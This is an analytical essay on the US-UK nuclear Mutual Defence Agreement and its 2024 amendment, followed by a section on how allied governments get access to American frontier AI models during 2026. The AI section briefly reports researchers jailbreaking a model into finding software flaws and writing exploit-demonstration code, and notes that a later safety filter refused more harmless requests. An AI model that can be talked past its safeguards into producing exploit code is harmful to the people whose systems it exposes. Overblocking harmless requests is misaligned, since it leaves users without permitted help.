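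Article IX applies equally to both countries, but the one that receives more information is likely to give up more rights. This worried the Labour politician George Brown, because Britain led the world in some kinds of civil reactor. In July 1958 he asked whether the government had agreed to anything that might surrender its patent rights in the reactor at Calder Hall, Britain's first nuclear power station. Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)* records R. A. Butler's reply that it had not. Article IX supports his answer, because it covers only inventions made after receiving the other country's information, and Calder Hall was already running.

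The UK Government's text of the 2024 amendment widens the article to cover inventions "employing or derived from" anything the two governments share under the Agreement, including unclassified information. The added words could cover an invention by an engineer who never looks at an American drawing but builds on a British design that someone else developed from it.

The amendment also changed who bears the cost of an accident. Before then, Britain's promise to cover American liability for reactors included claims by third parties. If a dockworker in Plymouth had blamed an American reactor part for an injury and sued the US government, Britain would have had to pay.

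A narrower "cross-waiver of claims", as the Ministry of Defence called it, replaced the promise. The recipient gives up its own claims against the supplier, except those under a contract, but does not promise to pay when somebody else sues. The United States therefore lost some protection, although the governments could still deal with outsiders' claims in individual contracts. The waiver applies in both directions and to everything the two countries share under the Agreement, so it would also protect Britain as a supplier.

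Pitt-Rashid described Britain's new right to supply naval reactors, parts and fuel to the United States as "future-proofing". Long before 2024, Britain had given the United States considerable information on how to design submarines and make them quieter, in return for American reactor technology. Article II already allowed Britain to share information on military reactors, so the 2024 amendment mainly added the hardware and fuel.

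### Who gained more?

British officials accept that Britain gained more. In 2024, Lord Boateng suggested to Pitt-Rashid that the United States subsidised Britain's nuclear forces. Pitt-Rashid agreed but said that Britain also subsidised America's "to some extent". He accepted that the net benefit went to Britain and that more goods entered the country than left it. He could not say how much money Britain had saved, because the savings came from work it had never needed to do.

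Lorna Arnold, a historian of the British nuclear programme, similarly concluded that the early exchanges necessarily favoured Britain but "were not entirely one-sided". She thought the British were equal or perhaps superior to the Americans in electronics and high explosives, and had valuable ideas in many other areas. This fits the AEC's reaction in 1958, when it wanted particular British developments but no complete British weapon. Because the AEC had some reason to praise the exchange to the committee that oversaw it, its frank comments on how far Britain lagged are more convincing.

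In a 1985 report, the State Department's intelligence bureau went further, concluding that the United States had been "profoundly involved and benefited greatly". This is evidence that the returns continued long after the first meetings. It does not contradict Arnold, because the United States could have benefited greatly even if Britain benefited more.

Kwong (2026) argues in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* that Washington should not underestimate what it gets from the relationship. She accepts that Britain may benefit more, but says the United States gains from British peer review of American work, "red-teaming" (deliberately looking for flaws in it), payments for Trident and the two-way exchange of propulsion technology.

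Peer review is the most persuasive of these. Very few people are cleared to check a warhead design, and those in the same laboratory may share the same assumptions. British scientists have worked separately enough to notice different problems, but have seen enough American information to understand what they are checking. Their advice has probably become more valuable since 1992, because neither country can now settle a disagreement with a full nuclear test. Pitt-Rashid similarly said that separate scientific communities could bring "fresh perspectives" to shared problems.

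Her other examples are weaker evidence of a return under the Agreement. Britain pays for Trident missiles under the separate sales agreement and has no current plan to sell naval reactors to the United States. The United States also gains from having a second nuclear power in NATO, as Pitt-Rashid argued, though it is hard to know how much of that benefit depends on American help.

Britain probably gained more than the United States, even on a generous count of these benefits. The Agreement could still be a good bargain for the United States, because sharing an existing design costs much less than developing it, and even a modest British improvement could be worth more than the expense of sharing. The risk of a leak is a greater drawback than that expense, but its value in money is hard to estimate.

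Lord Boateng asked what would happen if a future president objected to the imbalance and wanted to even it out. Pitt-Rashid replied that this would be a matter for negotiation. The president could not demand equal value under the Agreement, but could use Article I to share less.

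## Renewal, termination and Britain's dependence

A supplier has always been free to share less. Until 2024, Article III bis, which covers weapon parts and nuclear materials, also had an expiry date and would have lapsed if the two governments had not kept extending it. The rest of the Agreement, including the exchange of weapon designs, has been in force since August 1958 and has never needed renewal.

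Official accounts often miss this distinction. The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Adjusting to new realities* (2026) says the Agreement "has historically been renewed every ten years". The Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* treats the 2014 amendment as an extension of the whole Agreement to 2024. The Ministry of Defence was more careful, telling Parliament that "certain provisions" would expire at the end of 2024. If the governments had missed that deadline, the United States could still have shared warhead designs with Britain, but it could not have used Article III bis to send the parts.

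### Ten amendments

The U.S. Department of Energy counts ten amendments since 1958. The first nine affected Article III bis as follows:

| Signed | Effect on Article III bis |
|---|---|
| May 1959 | Created the article, with an expiry date at the end of 1969 |
| September 1968 | Left the expiry date alone |
| October 1969, July 1974, December 1979 | Added about five years each time |
| June 1984, May 1994, June 2004, July 2014 | Added ten years each time |

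Lord Coaker, a defence minister, told peers that neither country's nuclear programme had given a clear reason for these intervals, according to Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024). The deadlines were still useful because officials negotiating an extension could update other articles at the same time. In 2004, for example, they also revised the Agreement's Security Annex to match current practice on vetting staff and guarding sites, according to a message from President Bush quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy.

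The tenth amendment, signed on 25 July 2024, removed the deadline. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), a note from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, sets the old and new wording side by side. The main change was to delete the phrase "prior to December 31, 2024". The amendment came into force on 14 November, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election and about seven weeks before the old deadline.

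Transfers can now continue unless somebody decides to stop them. Under the old text, a distracted Congress or an unfriendly president could have ended them by letting the expiry date pass. The change helps Britain more than the United States because Britain receives more. But the United States has not promised to send any particular amount. It "shall transfer enriched uranium" only in quantities, at times and on terms "as may be agreed", so it can still decline to agree to the next shipment.

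British and American scientists exchange weapon information under Article II, which never had an expiry date and which either country can still leave. Progressive International's *Starmer Permanently Ties UK Nuclear Arsenal To Washington* (2024) therefore criticised the wrong article when it claimed that the change left British weapons "forever reliant on US military scientists". Coaker also pointed out that the amendment does not oblige Britain to buy anything from the United States or to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Britain does depend on American help, but because of decades of decisions about missiles, factories and staff.

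### How either country could leave

Article XII keeps the Agreement in force until both countries agree to end it. The one exception is Article II, which either country can end without the other's consent by giving a year's notice, but only at the end of a fixed term. The first term lasted ten years and each later one lasts five.

The Agreement took effect on 4 August 1958, so the first term ended in August 1968. Later terms have ended every five years, most recently in August 2023. The next opportunity is August 2028, and a government that wanted to use it would have to give notice by August 2027. If it missed that date, it would have to wait until August 2033.

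The 2024 amendment did not change these terms. In the UK Government's text, it relabelled the existing paragraph of Article XII as paragraph A and added three new paragraphs after it. In September 2024 the Nuclear Information Service described the same right to leave on a year's notice, in a report quoted by the Arms Control Association. Luke Pollard, another defence minister, called the Agreement "enduring in its entirety" in a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Defence's *USA* (2025). This is true only in the sense that no part of the Agreement now has an expiry date.

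Either country can decide alone to stop sharing weapon designs, but neither can formally end Article III bis, which covers parts and materials, by itself. When the governments added that article in 1959, they had less need for an exit clause because it would expire anyway. In 2024 they removed the expiry date without adding an exit clause.

Lord Verdirame, an international lawyer who supported the change, thought the old expiry date had been out of place. He believed the two countries would always have needed to agree on how to wind down their nuclear cooperation and to do it in stages. That is a fair description of an orderly separation, but a supplier determined to stop would not need to use Article XII.

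Under Article I, the United States can withhold anything it judges an "unreasonable risk" without giving notice or waiting for August 2028. It could withhold a single drawing tomorrow, or refuse every British request for a year, while the Agreement remained formally in force. Britain could object that a blanket refusal made the promise to exchange information meaningless, but it could not force the United States to hand anything over.

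Article I also applies only while both countries take part in an international arrangement for their mutual defence. NATO has always met this condition. If the United States left NATO, the duty to cooperate could lapse without either government ending the Agreement, unless both countries took part in another arrangement that qualified.

### What would happen to shared secrets

Each country would retain what it had learned from the other if the Agreement ended, but the original Article XII did not address this. The 2024 amendment added paragraph B, under which everything the countries shared before termination keeps most of its existing protection. If the Agreement ended in 2035, Aldermaston would still have to guard American drawings, get American permission before showing them to France, and use them only for defence plans in both countries' interests. The rules on patents and the waiver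 of claims would also continue.

The paragraph does not require either country to return or destroy anything. Britain could therefore keep its American data and continue maintaining warheads that draw on it. Demanding the data back would achieve little, because the scientists who had read it would remember much of it.

If one country ended only Article II, the new paragraph would not be needed, since the articles on security and on passing information to other nations would remain in force.

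These surviving promises would be harder to enforce than the present ones, because neither country could penalise a breach by withholding further secrets. National secrecy laws would still apply to individual scientists and officials, but the governments have agreed to settle disagreements only by consulting each other. If a quarrel ended the Agreement, for instance, they might disagree about whether a British defence plan was still in "the mutual interests of the two countries", and no court or arbitrator could decide the question. They presumably accepted this risk because neither would want to show a judge the evidence.

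### Congress, Parliament and the 2024 amendment

The expiry date had given the British Parliament its only regular occasion to examine the Agreement, but Parliament had made little use of it. Lord Goldsmith, who chaired the Lords International Agreements Committee, told peers in October 2024 that the amendments of 1994, 2004 and 2014 had received no debate or committee report. He was not quite right about 2014, because David Lidington had defended the Agreement in a debate that year, but no committee had reported on that year's amendment.

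The British government makes treaties on its own authority, but Parliament has 21 sitting days to object before ratification. According to UK Parliament's *Treaties subject to the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a Commons vote against ratification delays it, and if a minister disagrees with the vote, the Commons gets another 21 sitting days. If only the Lords vote against ratification, the minister can go ahead after making a statement.

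According to Goldsmith, Congress had 90 days of continuous session to review the amendment. The relevant committees first had 30 days of consultation, and then both houses had 60 days in which they could pass a joint resolution of disapproval.

The difference between 21 days and 90 is smaller than it looks. Ministers laid the amendment before Parliament on 26 July, according to UK Parliament (2024), and the Lords debated it 89 calendar days later, on 23 October. But most of those days fell in the summer and party conference recesses, when the committee could not easily hold hearings. Lord Hannay, a committee member, complained that it had held only one session with officials and had heard from no minister or outside expert.

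At the International Agreements Committee's session on 8 October, Pitt-Rashid at first described several of the changes as "housekeeping". Lord Boateng asked whether that word covered a change that reduced Parliament's ability to scrutinise the Agreement. Pitt-Rashid withdrew it and accepted that Parliament was losing "a procedural opportunity". He defended the change mainly by arguing that Article III bis would now match the rest of the treaty and that the governments could still review the text whenever they wished. When pressed, he conceded that keeping the expiry date would be no great disadvantage, but he did not expect the United States to react well if Britain reopened the matter.

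Lord Fox thought removing the review was a step backwards, because officials would now have to start a process from scratch whenever they wanted to change something. The Agreement's history lends his view some support. Eight of its ten amendments extended or removed the expiry date, and the governments may find it harder to make time for updates when nothing forces them to meet.

The International Agreements Committee accepted the indefinite extension but wanted to replace the scrutiny that would be lost. Its *Scrutiny of International Agreements* (2024) drew the amendment to the attention of the House and asked the government to report to Parliament on the Agreement every ten years. Such a report would not need American consent.

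Coaker replied that the government was "content to explore" how to meet the committee's intention, which fell short of a promise. Lord Anderson of Swansea observed that a minister's assurance is very different from a legal duty, and Baroness Smith, a Liberal Democrat, worried that a government in ten years' time might be less open. No statute requires a ten-yearly report, so the practice would depend on the goodwill of the government in office. Parliament published the UK Government's *Government response Scrutiny of International Agreements* (2025) on 10 January 2025. Two days earlier, the committee's chair had written to John Healey, the defence secretary, about that response (International Agreements Committee, *Letter from the Chair to the Rt Hon John Healey MP*, 2025).

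On 16 March 2026, the Lords debated how Parliament examines treaties in general. Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) records Goldsmith quoting a witness who had called the existing law "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability". He asked ministers to grant one extension of up to 21 days whenever the committee gave good reasons, unless there was an operational need to hurry. Baroness Chapman, answering for the government, said it would consider requests case by case but did not plan to change the law. She pointed out that Canada's parliament has as much time as Britain's, and that Australia's and New Zealand's have less.

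Any later amendment to the Agreement that needs ratification will therefore go through the same short procedure. Some changes may not reach Parliament at all. The 2024 text lets the governments make "implementing instruments" to carry out the Agreement, and Goldsmith warned in the 2026 debate that ministers can avoid scrutiny by choosing a form of agreement that does not require ratification. The main safeguard in the Agreement is that its terms override any implementing instrument that conflicts with them.

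### Who can fire, and who supplies

Arguments about Britain's dependence often confuse permission to use the weapons with help in keeping them working. Britain does not need American permission to launch Trident, although Hansard records an MP telling the House of Commons that it "cannot be launched without US approval". The prime minister alone can authorise a launch, and a British crew would carry it out. No American officer on board holds a key, as one did at each Thor missile, and the crew does not need a code from Washington. The missile navigates using its own instruments and the stars, so the United States could not stop it by switching off a satellite.

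Political independence is harder to prove than technical independence. Kwong reports doubts about whether Russia believes Britain would launch a nuclear strike without American involvement or even approval. She thinks Russia takes the British force seriously anyway, and that a second government able to order a strike complicates Russian planning.

Britain depends on the United States for supply and design. It builds its own warheads but buys some of their non-nuclear parts from the United States, along with the aeroshell, the casing that protects the warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. It also has rights to a number of Trident missiles in a stock shared with the US Navy, which services them at Kings Bay, Georgia, where British submarines collect them. In the early 1980s the British government chose to use Kings Bay instead of building its own servicing plant in Scotland because it was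 cheaper.

Three American decisions show how this kind of dependence can cause trouble even between close allies.

In 1960 Eisenhower agreed to let Britain buy Skybolt, a ballistic missile that a bomber could launch from far outside Soviet air defences. Macmillan's government then cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile. Skybolt's costs rose and its early flight tests failed, and the United States had better missiles coming into service. In late 1962 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to cancel Skybolt. This hardly affected American security, but it left Britain without a replacement for its bombs and short-range missiles, which were carried by aircraft that Soviet defences could increasingly shoot down.

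Kennedy offered to split the cost of finishing Skybolt. Macmillan refused to pay for a weapon that the Americans had publicly written off, and obtained Polaris instead. Polaris was a better system, but the first British submarine to carry it did not go on patrol until 1968. Macmillan also had to argue for the deal at a summit, where both leaders knew that a refusal might bring down his government, so a later prime minister could not count on the same result.

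British nuclear testing ended in a similar way. Britain had tested only in Nevada since 1962, and by the 1990s it no longer had a usable site of its own. In 1992 Congress passed a law that suspended American tests for nine months and allowed only a few after that. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly, and Bill Clinton extended the suspension the following year. British officials had wanted to continue testing, but the Agreement gave them no right to use the Nevada site, and Britain's test in November 1991 was its last.

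Aldermaston had to learn to look after its warheads with computer models, laboratory experiments and old test data. This made Britain more dependent on the exchange, because the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and Britain only 45.

The most recent case is the W93, a new warhead that the United States is developing for its own submarines. Britain plans to replace its present warhead with a British design that will use the same new American aeroshell, the Mark 7. In February 2020 American officials revealed the plan before British ministers had announced it to Parliament. That spring Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, took the unusual step of writing to members of Congress to ask them to fund the W93, and told them their support was critical to the British programme. The House Appropriations Committee left the money out of its bill that summer, but Congress restored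 it at the end of the year.

A British defence secretary was in effect lobbying for American funding on which his own programme depended. If Congress had refused it, Britain could still have designed a warhead, but it would have had to pay the full cost of a new aeroshell or fit the warhead into an old one. Aldermaston would also have had fewer American colleagues working on the same problems.

None of these American decisions broke the Agreement. Washington was putting its own costs and politics first, not trying to pressure Britain. A stronger treaty could not easily prevent such decisions, because the United States would be unlikely to promise to keep building a missile or warhead it no longer wanted.

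### The argument in 2026

Relations between the two governments worsened in 2026, particularly after Britain at first refused to let American forces use its bases to attack Iran. That spring, two parliamentary committees reported that Britain relied too heavily on the United States. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy called for more work to reduce this reliance and recommended closer nuclear collaboration with France. Radio Royal's news report on the committee's findings, *UK and NATO allies need to prepare to defend Europe without US*, lists the maintenance of Trident missiles among the arrangements that political tension could make less reliable.

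The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee blamed a "dependency culture" for the decline of Britain's own military capabilities. It wanted Britain to rebuild its ability to act alone where this was feasible and in its interest, but it did not recommend a sharp break, which it thought would leave Britain less safe and less prosperous. The committee was writing about defence as a whole, and that ability is probably hardest and most expensive to rebuild in nuclear weapons.

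Pitt-Rashid told the Lords in 2024 that doing without American help would "probably be more expensive" and that parts of the work would be more complex. Kwong, writing in June 2026, thinks the costs would have been much greater and "plausibly unsustainable". Neither gave a figure. Kwong's view seems closer to the truth, because Britain has never had to develop large parts of the missile system, and Pitt-Rashid, as an official defending the treaty before Parliament, had good reason to play down the dependence.

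She mainly wanted to persuade Americans that they would lose from a rupture too. She expects Britain would then restrict or withdraw other military support, including access to the air base at Fairford in England and the joint base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. This gives Britain some leverage, which it lacked when Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946. In a crisis, the United States would feel the loss of a base within days, whereas losing American technical help would damage the British force gradually, and that damage might take decades to repair.

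### How long Britain could carry on

The answer depends on what stopped. Missiles come under the separate sales agreement, so the United States could end the exchange of warhead information and still service Trident. The following estimates are rough judgements that assume a complete end to American help, including with missiles:

| British activity | Main American contribution | How long it could probably continue |
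|---|---|---|
| Ordering a launch | None | As long as the weapons work |
| Fuelling submarines | Enriched uranium, much of it already in Britain | Decades |
| Keeping existing warheads in service | Some parts, materials and technical advice | Years, probably with fewer warheads over time |
| Bringing in the new warhead | Aeroshell and shared research | Only after a redesign and a long delay |
| Keeping missiles reliable | Servicing and spare parts | Months with full confidence, perhaps a few years with less |

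Fuel is the least urgent problem, given Britain's large stock of enriched uranium. Warheads would need attention sooner, because about 5 per cent of their tritium decays each year and in 2004 Britain closed the reactors that used to produce it. Aldermaston could take tritium from some warheads to top up others, so a shortage would reduce the number of working warheads before it disabled them all. British engineers could probably learn to make most of the other American parts, but each replacement would need testing and approval without a nuclear explosion to confirm that it worked.

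Britain would at least start with a working industry. Pitt-Rashid pointed to Aldermaston's large staff and a plan to double the number of apprentices and graduates entering nuclear work. But he said that much of the present effort goes into rebuilding capabilities that Britain had not used much in the 1990s and 2000s. Lord Fox noted that the large civil nuclear programme from which the weapons programme could once draw expertise has mostly gone. Britain's next class of missile submarines, due in the early 2030s, will also make "great use of US technology", according to Pitt-Rashid.

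The missiles are the most serious weakness. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party group that included former defence and foreign secretaries, judged that without any American cooperation the British force would probably last for months rather than years. The estimate makes more sense as a warning about how soon Britain would lose confidence in a force that is supposed to be ready every day than as a prediction that missiles already aboard a submarine would suddenly fail. Britain could probably keep some of those missiles usable for longer by sending fewer on patrol and accepting more doubt about whether they would work.

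If the United States ended only the exchange under the Agreement, the force would last much longer. Britain would keep its existing warheads, its test records and what it had learned from the Americans, and could probably maintain a reduced stockpile for many years. Work on the new warhead would be harmed first. Replacing Trident itself would take Britain well over a decade. Buying from France would not be quick either, because the French submarine missile is too wide for British launch tubes.

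## How allied governments get access to frontier AI models now

Allies rely on American AI models that run on computers American companies control, and there is no public evidence that any allied government holds the weights of the most capable ones. Allies can therefore lose access within hours, as happened on 12 June 2026. Losing American help would weaken Britain's nuclear force more slowly, over months or years.

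A government can have four kinds of access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time:

| Kind of access | What the government can do | Allies known to have it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send requests to a model on the supplier's computers | Most, for models on general sale; a smaller group for restricted models |
| Early access for testing | Examine a model before its release, usually still on the supplier's computers | Britain and, for one restricted model, a few others |
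| Weights on isolated government computers | Run the model on secret data with no outside connection | No public evidence for restricted models |
| Full possession of weights | Copy, alter and move the model freely | No public evidence, except for models that anyone can download |

With hosted access, the supplier can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, keeps customer data from one of these models for thirty days so it can investigate misuse. A defence ministry would hesitate to send secrets to such a service.

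If a government runs a model on isolated computers, the supplier can neither read its requests nor switch the model off remotely. A contract or encryption can still prevent the government from copying the model file. Google sells a version of its Gemini models for customers' own disconnected servers, so some allied governments may already run a commercial model this way.

Any government can have its own copy of an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, finds that some of these models are approaching the best closed ones in tests of hacking ability. The closed models are still better at the hardest work, working out how to exploit a known flaw.

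### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because they can find and exploit weaknesses in software better than almost any human expert, which makes them useful for both defending and attacking computer networks. In April 2026 it gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to selected companies and American agencies under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools.

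Allies wanted to join. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, citing Politico, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. An ally benefits when an American company fixes software both countries use, but someone with access to the model still has to check the systems only the ally uses.

Only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first. Australia waited two months for access to the preview, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney. In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes how the European Union negotiated directly with the company to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At that stage, allies negotiated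 mainly with a private company.

The US government was already taking a larger role. On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the wider access, the White House published an executive order that asked developers to let the US government preview certain models before any other trusted partner. Participation was voluntary. A classified threshold determined which models the order covered, so an allied government could not find out whether a model it wanted was covered.

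### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality when they logged in, so it shut both models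 down for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

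Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence contradicting its account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told members of Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when asked who had done the analysis. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

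The government's worry was reasonable, because Fable and Mythos were the same model and only the safeguards kept the public from using the restricted abilities. But banning foreigners was an odd response. The order left American criminals legally free to use Fable, and a jailbreak works equally well for them. It also applied the same ban to British officials as to Russian intelligence officers.

### Is using a model an export?

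The order's legal basis was also unusual. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, an American website on national security law, such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert quoted in the teiss article *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said Commerce had never used the second power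 before.

Both powers require an export. Sending technology abroad counts as one, and so does releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone who uses Fable in London receives only answers and never sees the weights or the source code. American regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and they decided in 2016 that having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

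Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs. That is also possible but laborious, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a release.

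The argument against Commerce seems stronger for hosted access, but it would not protect someone who sent the actual weights. The essay concludes that access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. Even so, American export law has no standing category for them. The Biden administration planned one, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created it. Nuclear weapon designs, by contrast, have been Restricted Data since 1946, and no one has to write a letter to make them so.

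On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives questioned the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access. A company sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which ended the dispute before any court had decided whether using a model is an export.

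The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (November 2026) announces controls on the remote use of advanced chips and servers. It leaves open whether asking questions of somebody else's model is also controlled, since that is a different activity from renting a powerful computer to train one's own.

### How the controls ended

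American users regained access first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), and Anthropic restored the model for a group of American organisations. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Lutnick wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

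Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick cited commitments to detect security risks and cooperate with the government when he lifted the controls.

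Foreign Glasswing members did not automatically regain access to Mythos when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

This soon became the normal arrangement. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, quotes two people familiar with the matter who said in July that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. But OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, starting with a small number of American organisations.

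In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally cannot look up what it must do to qualify for access to American frontier models, as it can for nuclear information by reading section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act.

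### How allies reacted

The controls coincided with a summit of the G7, a group of large democracies, at Evian in France. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that Washington would make no exception for G7 allies. The report is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the order, which named no exempt countries. RUSI found that the meeting between G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies produced nothing conclusive on access.

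More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. They complained that the order took a good defensive tool away from people repairing software while attackers could use other models. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, was milder and spoke of "teething problems", though he also wanted Australia to "build some agency" in AI.

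Others looked for alternatives. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for what they called Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission was already promoting European technology. The United States Studies Centre doubts that Australia should follow, noting that France, Japan and several other countries have spent heavily on AI without matching the best American or Chinese models. A weaker national model might still be worth having as a backup in case access to stronger foreign models is lost.

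NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. European governments wanted dependable access to frontier models. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. The US State Department agreed that every ally should adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but did not settle which allies could have which models. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

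Before the summit, an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and predicted that they would talk privately instead. NATO could not have settled who gets access to frontier models anyway, because it neither owns the models nor controls American export licences.

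Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries whose governments could use future models. The United States Studies Centre also suggests graded access, with the most powerful models open only to security agencies and vetted defenders. The German Marshall Fund wants a transatlantic working group to settle disputes before they lead to another shutdown. It argues that Washington needs its allies too, because the Netherlands, Japan and others make equipment essential for producing advanced chips.

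### Britain's testing access and the defence partnership

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives it an advantage that most allies lack. The institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, often before release. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards alongside the US government and private testers in the weeks before the model's launch.

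Testing gives Britain early warning of what a model can do and gives the developer free expert criticism, but it does not provide the armed forces with a model to use. AISI's part in the testing also did not exempt Britain from the June order.

In the same month RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed that the two countries cooperate on securing frontier AI. They would need to do this before sharing any model weights, because a thief could get the same model by copying the weights from whichever country was less secure.

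At the United Nations on 22 September, Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July, announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) names the bodies involved as the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The taskforce reports to the head of the British armed forces and is meant to get AI into military use quickly, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

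The partners are to develop AI and autonomous systems that work together and help protect infrastructure, from sea lanes to air space. The announcement describes the "launch of work", which suggests that the partners had not yet settled the details. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that Burnham gave none in his speech. He also met President Trump that day, but AI is not among the subjects listed in *PM meeting with President Trump of the United States* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

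The British announcement contains no promise of access to frontier models, let alone their weights. Two armed forces can build compatible drones or share submarine-detection software without either receiving a general-purpose model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

By the end of September, the White House had asked American developers to stop giving their models to AISI, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of reports in The Telegraph and Politico. Officials argued that the developers were American and that the United States should test their models first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new Mythos 5.1.

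The administration allowed early access again by 12 October. Britain got its testing rights back within weeks, which suggests it has some influence in Washington. But the official argument was about who should test first, and a short delay for AISI could have addressed that without a complete stop. Since the companies had complied with an informal request, the White House could presumably stop the testing again the same way.

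The two countries' broader technology agreement is no firmer. The Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 covered joint AI research and the promotion of AI exports. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as an informal memorandum that the governments had only partly revived by October 2026. Talks had stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, which are unrelated to whether Britain can keep a model safe.

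### Weights on a classified computer

The nearest known case of a government holding frontier weights is in the United States. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The model was installed that year. Because Venado runs on a classified network, the scientists can use the model for secret work that they could not send to a commercial service.

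Los Alamos already had much of what this requires, including cleared staff, guarded buildings and a very large computer. The transfer was also domestic, so it involved no export. The laboratory can run the model but may not have the right to alter it or pass it on, so the case belongs with weights on isolated computers and may fall well short of full possession.

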